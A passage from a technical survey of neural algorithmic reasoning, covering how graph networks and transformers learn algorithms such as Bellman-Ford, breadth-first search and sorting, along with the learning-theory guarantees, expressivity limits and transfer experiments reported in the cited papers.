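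When training continued from the exact compiled parameters, average scores on the two compiled algorithms fell to 81% and 82%. Results varied with the order of the training examples, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Ordinary training can therefore move a network away from the correct algorithm as well as fail to find it. These solutions may be unusually fragile because compiled parameters are mostly zeros and each remaining one matters.

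Depth-first search, however, averaged only 11.82%. Its traces are longer and more complicated than those of breadth-first search, so Saldyt and Kambhampati tested whether length or complexity explained the low score. They lengthened the breadth-first traces by making the search visit one neighbour at a time, and it still averaged 92.90%. They then cut the depth-first traces down to the parent pointers and the marks for visited nodes, and the average was still only 11.66%. They suspect that training works best for algorithms that can do much of their work in parallel.

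### A ten-parameter circuit

Training sometimes produces a network that follows the algorithm. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the part of a trained network that performs the computation, called a circuit. The method runs the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy, in which every edge weight is zero and the starting values of the source and the other nodes are swapped. It estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference between the two outputs, and assembles the most important connections into complete paths from input to output.

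They applied this to a two-layer network that computes two rounds of Bellman-Ford. They trained it on a few graphs of up to six nodes, with a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero, a combination that has formal guarantees. Out of 18,240 connections, the method recovered a circuit of ten parameters, the smallest that theory predicts for this task. The network had become accurate on large graphs long before training pruned it to that circuit.

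He, Jenne and colleagues found a shortcut in a second network, which was trained on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together. The network derived its breadth-first search answers from the path lengths it computed for Bellman-Ford. This gives correct answers without a separate search, because a node has a path length exactly when the search can reach it.

### Learning sub-steps one at a time

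If ordinary training rarely produces networks that follow the algorithm, designers can try to leave less room for shortcuts. In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) divided algorithms into sub-steps and trained a network on each.

A transformer was trained on selection sort, which repeatedly takes the smallest remaining number. The training lists had up to eight numbers, and the network sorted fewer than 10% of lists correctly at length 100. Its attention was sharp for about the first eight outputs and then blurred, and it often repeated a number. At each step it had to work out which numbers remained and which of them was smallest.

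The execution engine separates choosing which items matter from processing them. A mask, with one yes-or-no mark per item, hides the items that don't matter at the current step. The main network reads only the visible items and outputs a number and a pointer to that number's position. A small second network computes the next mask from the old mask and the pointer.

To merge the sorted lists [2, 5] and [3, 4], the network learns to treat the end marker after each list as larger than any number.

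| Step | Visible items | Output | Change to the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | Hide 2, show 5 |
| 2 | 5 and 3 | 3 | Hide 3, show 4 |
| 3 | 5 and 4 | 4 | Hide 4, show the second end marker |
| 4 | 5 and an end marker | 5 | Hide 5, show the first end marker |

When both visible items are end markers, the merge is complete. The network compares only two items at a time, however long the lists are. Yan and colleagues also wrote the numbers in binary, with one learned vector per bit, so that the network could handle numbers that weren't in its training data.

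After training on inputs of size 8, the engines scored 100% on selection sort, merge sort, Dijkstra's shortest paths and Prim's spanning trees at sizes up to 100, except for shortest paths on graphs of 92 and 97 nodes, where they scored 99.99% and 99.98%. An engine trained on one sub-step, such as comparison, also worked in both graph algorithms without retraining. Yan and colleagues decided how the engines connect, so the networks did not have to learn the overall order of the algorithm.

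### One step of a discrete network

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, restrict the state itself. Their network differs from the usual kind in three ways.

- After every step, each node and each edge must be in one of a small, fixed set of states, so no vector of arbitrary real numbers passes to the next step.
- Attention is hard, which means that each node receives one message, from the neighbour with the highest score, instead of a weighted average. A larger neighbourhood therefore cannot blur the message.
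- Numbers such as edge weights stay outside the states. They can influence only which neighbour a node chooses, and exact arithmetic updates them.

Yandex Research's web summary, *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning*, uses breadth-first search as its example. A node is either reached or not, and an edge either is a parent pointer or isn't. For example, a search could start from s in the earlier graph, which has edges s–a, a–b, b–c and s–c.

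| Step | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| 1 | reached | reached, points to s | not reached | reached, points to s |
| 2 | reached | reached, points to s | reached, points to a | reached, points to s |

In the second step, node b has two neighbours, a and c. The network scores them by their states, and they tie because both are reached. Position is used only to break ties, and the lower position wins, so b receives its message from a. Node b's own state is "not reached" and the message is "reached", so b changes to "reached". The edge from b to a becomes a pointer. If a had been unreached, b would have received its message from c, whatever their positions.

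For algorithms that compute with numbers, the states decide what happens to each number, and the network never does the arithmetic itself:

new number on node i = inc + keep × old number + Σⱼ push × number on the edge from j

new number on edge i–j = inc + keep × old number + push × number on node i

Each inc, keep and push is 0 or 1 and depends only on the current state of the node or edge it belongs to. Suppose Dijkstra's algorithm has found that node a is at distance 0.2 from the source, and the edge from a to b has weight 0.3. Node a pushes its 0.2 onto the edge, which keeps its 0.3 and so holds 0.5. The edge then pushes 0.5 to b. A network that computed this sum with learned weights might get 0.49, and such errors would add up along a path.

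Rounding to a state provides no gradient for training, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova train with a smooth, randomised choice and lower its temperature from 3.0 to 0.01, which makes it practically a hard choice. Unlike the networks of Ibarz and colleagues, theirs trains well with teacher forcing. If the network has learned the right transition, its output is exactly the true state, so it receives the same states in testing as in training.

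### Results at 1,600 nodes, and how to check them

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes from *SALSA-CLRS* and tested on graphs of up to 1,600. The table compares their results at 1,600 nodes with those of the Pointer Graph Network, averaged over five training runs.

| Algorithm, 1,600 nodes | Pointer Graph Network, nodes right | Pointer Graph Network, graphs entirely right | Discrete network, graphs entirely right |
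|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 23.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | 84.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Prim's spanning tree | 66.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Maximal independent set | 98.9% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Eccentricity | not applicable | 83.0% | 100% |

The discrete network made no errors at any smaller size either, and a single processor trained on all six algorithms also made no errors. Each single-algorithm network needed only 1,000 training steps and less than an hour on one graphics card. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the rounding to discrete states and kept the rest, the scores fell to the level of the older networks.

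A perfect score covers only the graphs in the test. Checking the trained network case by case gives stronger evidence. This is possible because a node's next state depends only on its own state and the one message it receives. For breadth-first search, that leaves four cases to check.

| Own state | State of the sender | Correct new state |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Reached | Not reached | Reached |
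| Not reached | Reached | Reached |
| Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The edge states have a similar finite list. The attention needs its own check. For an unreached node, a reached neighbour must score higher than an unreached one, and the mark for the best position must raise the score for every combination of states, so that it settles ties. None of these lists grows with the graph, so if every entry is right, each step matches the algorithm's on a graph of any size. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked the transitions of their trained networks by hand and found them correct.

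The check applies to one trained network at a time, so a network from another training run may fail it. It also doesn't test whether the network stops at the right step, because the length of the true trace set the number of steps in these tests. The design can't express every algorithm in the benchmark. With one message per node, for instance, a node can't average over its neighbours in a single step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova expect that adding vectors for pairs of nodes and for the whole graph could let the design express more algorithms, but they tested only the six.

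### Insertion sort with discrete roles

After diagnosing the official network, Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted these ideas to insertion sort. Their Discrete Neural Insertion Sort arranges the items in a chain, where each node exchanges messages only with its two neighbours. It follows the textbook's inner loop, which the benchmark's trace skips, moving an item left by one swap per step.

Each node has one of six roles: the item being inserted (k), the item to its left (i), the place where the current insertion began (j), the node that comes next, both j and k at once, or none of these. Neighbouring nodes share two edges, one in each direction. Each edge carries a bit, computed by ordinary code, that is 1 if the sender's value is larger than the receiver's, so the two edges carry opposite bits unless the values are equal. A learned gate on each edge controls whether the receiver takes the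 sender's value.

Inserting the 3 in the list 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 takes three steps.

| Step | Comparison | Action | List after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 3 | Swap, move i and k left | 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 |
| 2 | 4 and 3 | Swap, move i and k left | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | No swap, end of the loop | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 |

After step 3, the node holding 1 must become the new j. But it receives messages only from its neighbour, and the comparison that decides this happened at the other end of the list. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore added a virtual node, which reads all the edges and sends a summary to every item. An extra loss trains the summary to indicate whether the inner loop continues or ends.

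The network trained only on lists of 16 items. Running on its own predictions, it sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 items and got all roles and values right along the way. Without the extra loss on the virtual node, but with the same architecture and other training signals, it sorted 0% of the lists, even at length 16. It could still have learned something, since a list needs about 15 correct decisions to end the loop and one wrong decision can ruin it. But the network had all the information it needed for those decisions and did not learn to use it from the targets for roles and values.

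### How much is left to learn?

One objection is that the discrete networks score 100% because their designers wrote most of the algorithm. The table shows which parts the designers wrote and which parts the networks learned.

| System | What people supplied | What training found |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Execution Engines | The sub-steps, their order, and the intermediate results as targets | How to carry out each sub-step and how to update the mask |
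| Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning | The states and true traces, exact comparison and addition, the number of steps | Which neighbour to prefer, how states change, when to move or add numbers |
| Discrete Neural Insertion Sort | The chain, the comparison bits, six roles with their true sequence, the signal for the end of the loop | When to swap, how the roles move |

In their position paper, He and colleagues exclude networks that only execute a fixed algorithm. This doesn't exclude any of the three systems, because training sets their transition rules. But the rules can be tiny. The table for breadth-first search has four cases and takes a minute to write by hand, and anyone who can supply the true state at every step already has the program and could run it.

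Mylonas and Spyropoulos answer that they use sorting as a controlled case for finding out how much structure and supervision a faithful execution needs. They don't offer their network as a way to sort, since insertion sort does that exactly. They concede that more built-in knowledge makes the execution more reliable but requires people to know more of the solution in advance. Their 0% result supports part of this answer. With the chain, the roles and the comparison bits but without the right training signal, the network did not sort a single list, so those parts aren't enough on their own. But the people who chose the signal that fixed this already knew exactly which fact the network was missing.

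The objection carries less weight against Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. They used one architecture for six algorithms, changing only the encoders and decoders, and gave no targets for which neighbour a node should choose or which operation to apply to a number. They did supply the states, but they also trained discrete networks on breadth-first search from answers alone, searching over the number of states, the training sizes and the temperature schedule. No network reached a perfect validation score. The best ones with k node states mostly used them to label nodes by their distance from the start, and lost track of nodes farther away than k. This method is reasonable for shallow graphs but fails on deep ones, even with discrete states.

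Rodionov and Prokhorenkova conclude that such networks should have as few states as possible. A network with two node states and two edge states has no spare states to encode distances, so a perfect score on varied validation graphs would imply that it is correct on graphs of every size.

Mohsenvand's cold block, which trains on answers alone, without traces, comes closer to learning the states. In one experiment it works alongside a frozen language model and chains family statements, such as who is whose mother, to decide whether one person is another's ancestor. Two finite checks on the trained weights determine whether a layer is correct for any number of statements. All 23 layers that learned the task passed, and the proof assistant Lean verified the proof for nine of them. The guarantee assumes that the statements contain no cycles and that the language model has read them correctly.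 The comparison of counts is still built into the layer, but training determined what the bits mean.

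## What has been proved about learning algorithms from small examples?

The finite checks on discrete executors and on the cold block prove that one particular trained network is correct. A theorem about learning would be more general, stating which networks learn the right algorithm from which examples, so that nobody has to check each trained network. Researchers have proved several such theorems since 2019, but all make assumptions that the networks tested on the CLRS benchmark do not meet.

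### Why a matching structure needs fewer examples

A large enough feedforward network, which reads the whole input at once, can represent anything a graph network can. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) therefore asked whether graph networks need fewer training examples. They defined the sample complexity of a function as the smallest number of examples a network needs to learn it so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on a new input from the same distribution is at most ε.

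Their definition of algorithmic alignment uses this number. A network consists of n modules, such as the message function and the update function. Suppose that the network would carry out the algorithm if each module i computed a certain function fᵢ. The degree of alignment is then

A = n × (largest sample complexity of any fᵢ for its module)

Alignment is good when A is small, because what each module has to learn is then easy. By the theorem, A examples of the whole task are enough to learn it, with an error proportional to ε and a failure probability proportional to δ.

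A graph network can reproduce the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm if its modules learn a single step, which adds a distance to an edge weight and keeps the smallest result. A feedforward network has to learn the entire loop over nodes and rounds. Xu and colleagues derived a bound on the number of examples each network needs for a simpler task, adding up the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ numbers. The bound is larger for the feedforward network by a factor that grows as ℓ², because the graph network learns the squared difference once and applies it to every pair.

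The proof assumes that the modules train one after another, each with the correct results of its own sub-step as targets. Training with hints is similar, but in practice all modules train together. The proof also assumes that small changes in a module's input have only small effects on what it learns and outputs. The most important limitation is that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the theorem does not cover larger inputs.

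The experiments did train whole networks at once, and their results fit the theory. On a game that amounts to finding shortest paths with unknown costs, a graph network with four rounds reached 94% accuracy. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised its accuracy by 23%, compared with 0.2% for Deep Sets. Another task was to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of several treasures. A feedforward network got 9% right, but it got 100% right when the treasures were sorted by value, because it then only had to learn subtraction.

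Bellman-Ford uses dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a problem from solutions to smaller problems. Xu and colleagues argued that graph networks align with dynamic programming algorithms in general. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) makes the comparison more precise by drawing the network's and the algorithm's computations as diagrams and matching them.

### Straight lines outside the training data

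Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how networks behave on inputs unlike those in training. The modules of most graph networks use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged, so their outputs consist of straight or flat pieces. Xu and colleagues proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. The difference between the output's slope and the line's slope shrinks in proportion to 1 over the distance. A network that has learned x² between −1 and 1 might therefore continue with a slope of about 2 and give about 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9.

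The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained in infinitely small steps, a setting called the neural tangent kernel regime, in which mathematicians can calculate the result of training. In experiments, ordinary networks of various widths and depths behaved the same way almost immediately outside the training range.

This explains why it helps to build the minimum into the network. Suppose a node can be reached by routes of length 0.5 and 0.9. If the network takes a minimum over messages, the message function only has to add a distance and a weight. Addition is linear, so the learned function can stay correct for larger numbers. If the network adds up its messages, it needs nonlinear functions to recover the smaller length. For example, the message function could compute e^(−10x) for each route length x, and the update function could take the logarithm of the sum and divide it by −10,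 which gives 0.498. But both functions are curved, and the learned versions become linear beyond the range of the training data.

Xu and colleagues concluded that the non-linear parts of an algorithm should be built into the architecture or the input features, so that the network has to learn only nearly linear steps. They tested the use of input features by training a network to predict the movement of bodies under gravity. When they gave it a feature for each pair of bodies that already included the division by the cube of the distance, the network only had to add up forces, and it did better on masses and distances it had not seen.

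*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves its hypothesis about extrapolation only for finding the highest degree in a graph. An infinitely wide one-layer network that takes a maximum over nodes learns this task, provided the training graphs vary enough. Training only on cycles is not enough, since every node in a cycle has degree 2. The evidence for shortest paths is experimental. The paper's theorem that ReLU networks can learn linear functions does not cover shortest paths, because it requires training inputs in every direction, including negative ones, and distances and edge weights are never negative.

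### How two tiny graphs fix the parameters

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved a guarantee for Bellman-Ford itself. Their simplest network has five parameters, p, q, r, b and c, and performs one round:

new xᵥ = r × min over u of ( p·xᵤ + q·wᵤᵥ + b ) + c

Here xᵤ is the distance of node u so far, wᵤᵥ is the weight of the edge from u to v, and u ranges over v and its neighbours, with wᵥᵥ = 0. The network sets negative values to 0, both inside the minimum and at the end.

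Take a graph with two nodes, the source s and a node v, joined by an edge of weight a. At the start, s has distance 0, and v has a large placeholder β that stands for "unreached". After one round, v should have distance a. If the message from s is the smaller one, the network's output for v is r(qa + b) + c. Training on a = 2 and a = 4 gives two equations:

2rq + (rb + c) = 2

4rq + (rb + c) = 4

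Subtracting one from the other gives rq = 1, and so rb + c = 0.

The parameter p has no effect on this message, because the distance of s is 0. A graph with three nodes in a row, s–v–t, determines p in terms of r. Let the edges have weights 10 and 0, and start after the first round, when the distances are 0, 10 and β. In the next round, t should get distance 10. The message from v to t is 10p + b, so r(10p + b) + c = 10. Since rb + c = 0, it follows that rp = 1.

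On any other graph the rule now becomes

new xᵥ = min over u of ( xᵤ + wᵤᵥ )

which is exactly one round of Bellman-Ford, whatever the number of nodes. The separate parameters are still free to vary. For example, p = q = r = 1 and p = q = 2 with r = ½ give the same function.

The full proof has to rule out other ways of fitting the examples. If r were negative, p and q would have to be negative too. The message containing β would then always be the smallest, and v would get the same distance for every a. Setting negative values to 0 could also make the network fit one example by accident, as could v's own message. Nerem and colleagues used four different weights for each kind of graph, eight graphs in all, so that at least two examples of each kind satisfy the equations above. The requirement that s keeps distance 0 rules out a negative b offset by a positive c.

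Training does not have to be perfect. If the error at every node of the eight training graphs is below ε/20, then on any graph the output of one round is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct distance, plus or minus ε.

### Larger networks and a penalty on parameters

A network of realistic size has thousands of parameters, and a few tiny graphs cannot fix them all. Nerem and colleagues therefore added a penalty for every parameter that is not zero:

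loss = mean absolute error + η × number of non-zero parameters

A network with L layers, whose modules have m layers each, can carry out K rounds of Bellman-Ford with mL + mK + K non-zero parameters. Nerem and colleagues chose training graphs, mostly short paths, that no network can fit well with fewer. Each extra non-zero parameter adds η to the loss, so any network whose loss is within ε of the minimum, with ε smaller than η, has exactly this number. Its calculation then reduces to a simple rule like the one above, and the path graphs determine its scaling factors. With m = L = K = 2, the formula gives 10, the size of the circuit that He, Jenne and colleagues recovered from their trained network.

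After K rounds, the distances are within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the true ones on every graph whose edge weights add up to less than β, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. The theorem also requires η to be small.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of non-zero parameters directly, so the experiments penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead. The network had two layers and learned two rounds of Bellman-Ford, so Nerem and colleagues applied it three times to test six rounds. The table shows the average relative error on random graphs with about five edges per node.

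| Nodes | Two rounds, no penalty | Two rounds, penalty | Six rounds, no penalty | Six rounds, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.36% | 6.2% | 0.22% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.36% | 8.8% | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.35% | 9.5% | 0.41% |

The penalty helps, and the error hardly depends on the number of nodes. However, the guarantee weakens over long paths. If each application can be off by up to 1%, 32 applications can be off by as much as 37%. The theorem also covers distances, whereas the CLRS benchmark scores parent pointers.

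He and colleagues propose ranking guarantees by strength. The weakest kind shows that a network with the lowest possible loss carries out the algorithm. A stronger kind shows that a network close to the lowest loss is close to the algorithm. Nerem and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind. The strongest would also show that gradient descent finds such a network.

### Covering all graphs with a finite training set

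Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended the second kind of guarantee to more algorithms. Their theorem requires a measure of distance between inputs that meets two conditions. First, the outputs of the network and the algorithm must each change by at most a known multiple of the distance between inputs. Second, for any chosen radius, there must be a finite set of inputs such that every possible input, of any size, lies within that radius of one of them.

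The proof then adds up three sources of error. Suppose the network's output and the right answer each change by at most 5 per unit of distance between inputs, every input is within 0.01 of a training example, and the network's error on the training examples is at most 0.01. Moving from a new input to its nearest example changes the network's output by at most 0.05 and the right answer by at most 0.05, so the error on the new input is at most 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.11. During training, a penalty keeps the network's rate of change below the known bound.

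Finitely many graphs can cover infinitely many because a node's output in a network with K layers depends only on the graph within K steps of it, and a minimum depends only on the smallest message. A node with a thousand neighbours at distances between 0 and 1 is therefore close to one with ten neighbours spread over the same range. This works only if the input numbers come from a bounded range, so the theorem covers larger graphs but not larger numbers.

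Wittig and colleagues applied it to three kinds of algorithm.

- PageRank scores web pages by repeatedly averaging over neighbours. Stopping after K rounds leaves an error of at most ξᴷ, where ξ is the algorithm's damping factor. With ξ = 0.85, 29 rounds give an error below 0.01 on a graph of any size.
- K rounds of Bellman-Ford find shortest paths of up to K edges.
- Dynamic programming problems that can be written as shortest paths include the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The number of items must stay bounded, while the weight limit can grow.

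In general, the theorem proves only that a suitable training set exists, and finding it can take a lot of computation. For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues constructed a training set of K + 1 path graphs. They also replaced the count of non-zero parameters with a weighted sum of the parameters' absolute values, which works with gradient descent. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, for ε below ½, every distance x after K rounds is correct to within ε(x + 1). The proof requires exactly K layers and single-number messages, and the edge weights in the training graphs grow exponentially with K.

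Wittig and colleagues tested networks on two and three rounds. The test error was about 0.003 on graphs of both 64 and 1,024 nodes. Ordinary penalties on parameter size gave higher errors at 1,024 nodes, 0.006 for the plain sum of absolute values and 0.037 for the sum of squares. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches the required loss, though it did in these small cases.

### Exact learning from single instructions

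*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* does include training in its guarantee, by training on single instructions instead of graphs. A node's state is a string of bits, and each training example pairs a pattern in part of the string with the bits that should follow. Many feedforward networks train on these examples from different random starting points. The model then averages their outputs, rounds every number to 0 or 1, and sends part of the result to the node's neighbours. The rounding keeps small errors from building up from round to round.

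The table shows how the required training set size and the number of rounds grow. l is the number of bits per variable, D the largest number of edges at any node, n the number of nodes, and d the number of steps between the two nodes farthest apart.

| Algorithm | Training examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Message flooding (spreading a message to all nodes) | l·D² | D²·d |
| Breadth-first search | l·D³ | n(l·D + l·d + D²·d) |
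| Depth-first search | l·D³ | n·D(l + D²) |
| Bellman-Ford | l·D² | n²(l·D + l·d + D²·d) |

The last three need a separate number for every node, so with l bits they work on graphs of up to 2ˡ − 1 nodes. Going from 10 bits to 20 raises that limit from 1,023 nodes to about a million, while the training set only doubles. They take many rounds because each round performs only a tiny operation on bits. A more general theorem covers every algorithm in which nodes exchange messages with their neighbours and calculate in between, as long as degree and memory are bounded.

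The guarantee assumes that the averaged networks are infinitely wide, and its probability of holding approaches 1 as more of them are averaged. For breadth-first search, the number of networks needed grows as D⁶, where D is the highest degree, so doubling D requires about 64 times as many. Only message flooding required little enough computation to run with trained networks. In the main test, which used all seven-node trees, accuracy reached 100% once enough networks were averaged.

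The theorem shows that gradient descent can store a program exactly when given a complete list of its instructions, and that the stored program will run on larger graphs. It does not show that a network can find the program from answers alone.

### Graphs that message passing cannot tell apart

A network cannot execute some algorithms, however it is trained. In plain message passing, two nodes with the same starting vector and the same kinds of neighbours always receive the same new vector.

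- In the first, two triangles have edges of weight 1, and three edges of weight 2 join each corner of one triangle to a corner of the other.
- In the second, the nodes form a ring with edges of weight 1, and three edges of weight 2 join opposite nodes.

Two six-node graphs can have minimum spanning trees of different total weight, 6 and 5, even though every node in both graphs has two edges of weight 1 and one of weight 2. If all nodes start with the same vector, a message-passing network keeps them identical and gives the same answer for both graphs. Wittig and colleagues proved that no message-passing network without marked nodes can approximate the weight of a minimum spanning tree or the lengths of shortest paths. Marking the source is enough for shortest paths, but the weight of a minimum spanning tree requires a stronger form of marking. In their experiments, networks without a marked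 source had errors between 0.82 and 0.99 at 1,024 nodes. The CLRS benchmark avoids the problem by giving every node a different position number.

Networks that keep a state for each pair of nodes can tell more graphs apart than ordinary message passing can, but they also have limits. *FloydNet* proves that its network cannot distinguish two graphs if a standard test called 3-WL cannot. On 400 pairs of graphs chosen to be hard to tell apart, ordinary message passing distinguishes under 20% and FloydNet distinguishes 67.5%. A version with a state for every three nodes distinguishes 95.0%, but its work per layer grows with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

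Mohsenvand identified which constraint problems a pair-state network without position numbers can decide. A constraint problem asks whether variables can take values that satisfy a list of conditions. The network can decide a type of problem at every size exactly when checking pairs of variables through a third one always exposes any contradiction. Two-colouring a graph is one such problem. If a must differ from b, and b from c, then a and c must have the same colour, so an edge between a and c would be a contradiction. After training on problems with at most 32 variables, the network was right on every test problem with 500 variables.

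Systems of equations that fix whether sums of three variables are odd or even are not of this type. Every small group of variables can look consistent even though the whole system has no solution. An ordinary program solves such systems quickly by elimination, so the network fails because of its design, not because the problem is hard.

Wittig and colleagues showed that if a network sums its messages without averaging, no finite training set can cover all graphs in the way their theorem requires. Such a network can count a node's neighbours, and in graphs where every node is linked to every other, the number of neighbours can be 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. If the network's output can change only by a limited amount per unit of distance between graphs, these graphs must all lie at least a fixed distance apart. The theorem therefore does not apply to these networks, but other proofs might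 still show that they can learn to count.

### Why depth-first search needs many rounds

Even a network that can tell every node apart may need a number of rounds that grows with the input size. The argument for this compares two classes of problem. P contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NC contains those that many processors working together can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Every problem in NC is also in P. Whether every problem in P is also in NC is an open question, but most computer scientists expect that the answer is no.

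One round of a graph network is highly parallel. All nodes or pairs of nodes update at once, and processors can find the maximum of n messages in about log n steps by comparing them in pairs. A network that needs only a few rounds and stores its numbers with limited precision is therefore a fast parallel algorithm.

Shortest paths have fast parallel algorithms, and a network that keeps a state for each pair of nodes can double the length of the routes it covers in each round. By contrast, depth-first search with a fixed order of neighbours, the version in the CLRS benchmark, is P-complete, which means that a fast parallel algorithm can translate any problem in P into it. If a network solved this search problem at every size in a fixed number of rounds, or in a number that grew only like a power of log n, every problem in P would have a fast parallel algorithm, and NC would equal P.

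This limit concerns graphs of all sizes, so it does not contradict the cold block's perfect score at 64 nodes. It also assumes that the search visits neighbours in a fixed order. If any order is allowed, fast parallel methods that use random choices exist for undirected graphs.

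## Can a trained network be reused for other algorithms and real data?

Most of the networks described so far learn a single algorithm from clean, artificial inputs. Reusing a trained processor could reduce the training needed for another algorithm. It may also be the only way to apply an algorithm to a task for which nobody can record a trace.

Textbook algorithms seem well suited to reuse because many of them share parts. Prim's spanning-tree algorithm and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm both keep a queue of waiting nodes, each with a number called its key. Both repeatedly take out the node with the smallest key and update its neighbours' keys. They differ only in the key, which is the weight of the lightest edge from the node to the tree in Prim's algorithm and the distance from the source in Dijkstra's.

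### Steps from one algorithm, answers from another

Xhonneux, Deac and colleagues (2021), in *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?*, trained networks on Dijkstra's algorithm from its final answers alone, with the steps of Prim's algorithm as an aid. They repeated the test on finding the most reliable path, with the steps of the widest-path algorithm as the aid. The most reliable path has the highest product of edge probabilities, and the widest path is the route whose narrowest edge is as wide as possible.

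They tried three ways of reusing a processor that had already learned the first algorithm from its trace:

- freezing it, and training only a new encoder and decoder for the second algorithm;
- fine-tuning it, which means starting from its parameters and letting training change them;
- adding its frozen output to that of a second processor, which starts from random parameters and can learn.

They also tried joint training, in which one processor learns both algorithms at once, the first from its trace and the second from its answers. The training graphs had 20 nodes. The table shows the share of nodes assigned the wrong parent by a version of the network with a separate encoder for each algorithm.

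| Training | Dijkstra, 20 nodes | Dijkstra, 100 nodes | Most reliable path, 20 nodes | Most reliable path, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no reuse | 0.5% | 38.8% | 12.6% | 76.0% |
| Frozen processor | 6.3% | 89.5% | 19.9% | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuned processor | 3.4% | 96.2% | 19.1% | 77.4% |
| Two processors | 6.0% | 77.9% | 15.4% | 79.1% |
| Joint training | 1.9% | 28.2% | 16.6% | 26.7% |

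On Dijkstra's algorithm, every way of reusing a trained processor did worse than starting from random parameters. On the most reliable paths problem, only freezing the processor helped slightly on 100-node graphs. Training the two-processor version on three algorithms beforehand did not help.

Joint training clearly helped on the most-reliable-paths problem. Its benefit on Dijkstra's algorithm is doubtful, because a simpler version of the network had a lower error rate at 100 nodes when it learned from answers alone (19.4%) than with joint training (30.3%). Training the same simple network on Dijkstra's own steps cut the error rate to 6.4%, so another algorithm's steps were a poor substitute. For algorithms that update all nodes at once, such as Bellman-Ford, joint training hardly changed the share of wrongly predicted parent nodes. Xhonneux and colleagues think this is because graph networks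 already work that way and have less to learn from a related algorithm.

Fine-tuning can overwrite what a processor has learned, and freezing can leave it too rigid for a new task. Using two processors avoids both problems, since one keeps the old parameters while the other is free to change, but that version still failed. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore suspect that good parameters for one algorithm are not close to good parameters for a related one, even when the two procedures look alike. Joint training does not need them to be close, because it searches for one set of parameters that serves both algorithms, and the trace of the first rules out many sets that work only on small graphs. The researchers also mention another possible cause that matters for real data, which is that a new encoder may fail to learn the form of input a trained processor needs.

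### One processor for thirty algorithms

Xhonneux and colleagues combined algorithms with the same outer loop, whereas Ibarz and colleagues trained one processor on all thirty CLRS algorithms, many of which have little in common. Each algorithm kept its own encoders and decoders. The researchers trained on the algorithms in turn and updated the parameters after each one's batch, which worked better than collecting the gradients of all thirty before updating. A full run had 10,000 cycles through the algorithms, or 300,000 updates.

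When 30 algorithms share a processor, a sudden, very large error on one algorithm's distances produces an update that also damages the processor for the other 29. This is why Ibarz and colleagues put so much work into the stabilising changes described earlier, such as gradient clipping, before training on all the algorithms together. The shared processor then matched the single-algorithm networks on average, but not on every task.

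Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Book Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, studied which algorithms help each other. Their network can consult training examples while solving a problem, like a student in an open-book exam.

1. For each input, in testing as well as in training, the program draws 240 examples from the training set.
2. It picks two successive states from each example's trace and averages them over all the nodes, which gives one vector per example.
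3. After each processor round, every node's vector attends to these 240 vectors.
4. A gate mixes the result into the node's vector before the decoder reads it.

With examples from the task itself, the average score over the thirty tasks was 82.91%, compared with 75.98% for Triplet-GMPNN. The 82.91% average uses the best of three base networks for each task, but this explains little of the gain, because choosing the best of the same three from their published scores without examples gives only 76.09%. Heapsort rose from 31.04% to 85.71% and the Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matcher from 19.51% to 71.24%, while depth-first search fell from 47.79% to 40.79%.

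The examples' contribution is less clear. A single average vector cannot show how an example treated any particular item, and using 60 examples instead of 240 made little difference. The nodes also attend to the other nodes of the current input, so part of the gain may come from having an extra attention layer.

Li and colleagues then drew eight examples from each of the thirty tasks, while still training each network on only one task. The attention weights showed which other task each network used most. Surprisingly, only four of the thirty pairings were within the same family. Li and colleagues tested the pairings by training Triplet-GMPNN on each task together with its partner. The table shows some of the results on 64-item inputs.

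| Task | Trained alone | Trained with all thirty | Trained with one partner | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 31.04% | 55.62% | 46.63% | Activity selection |
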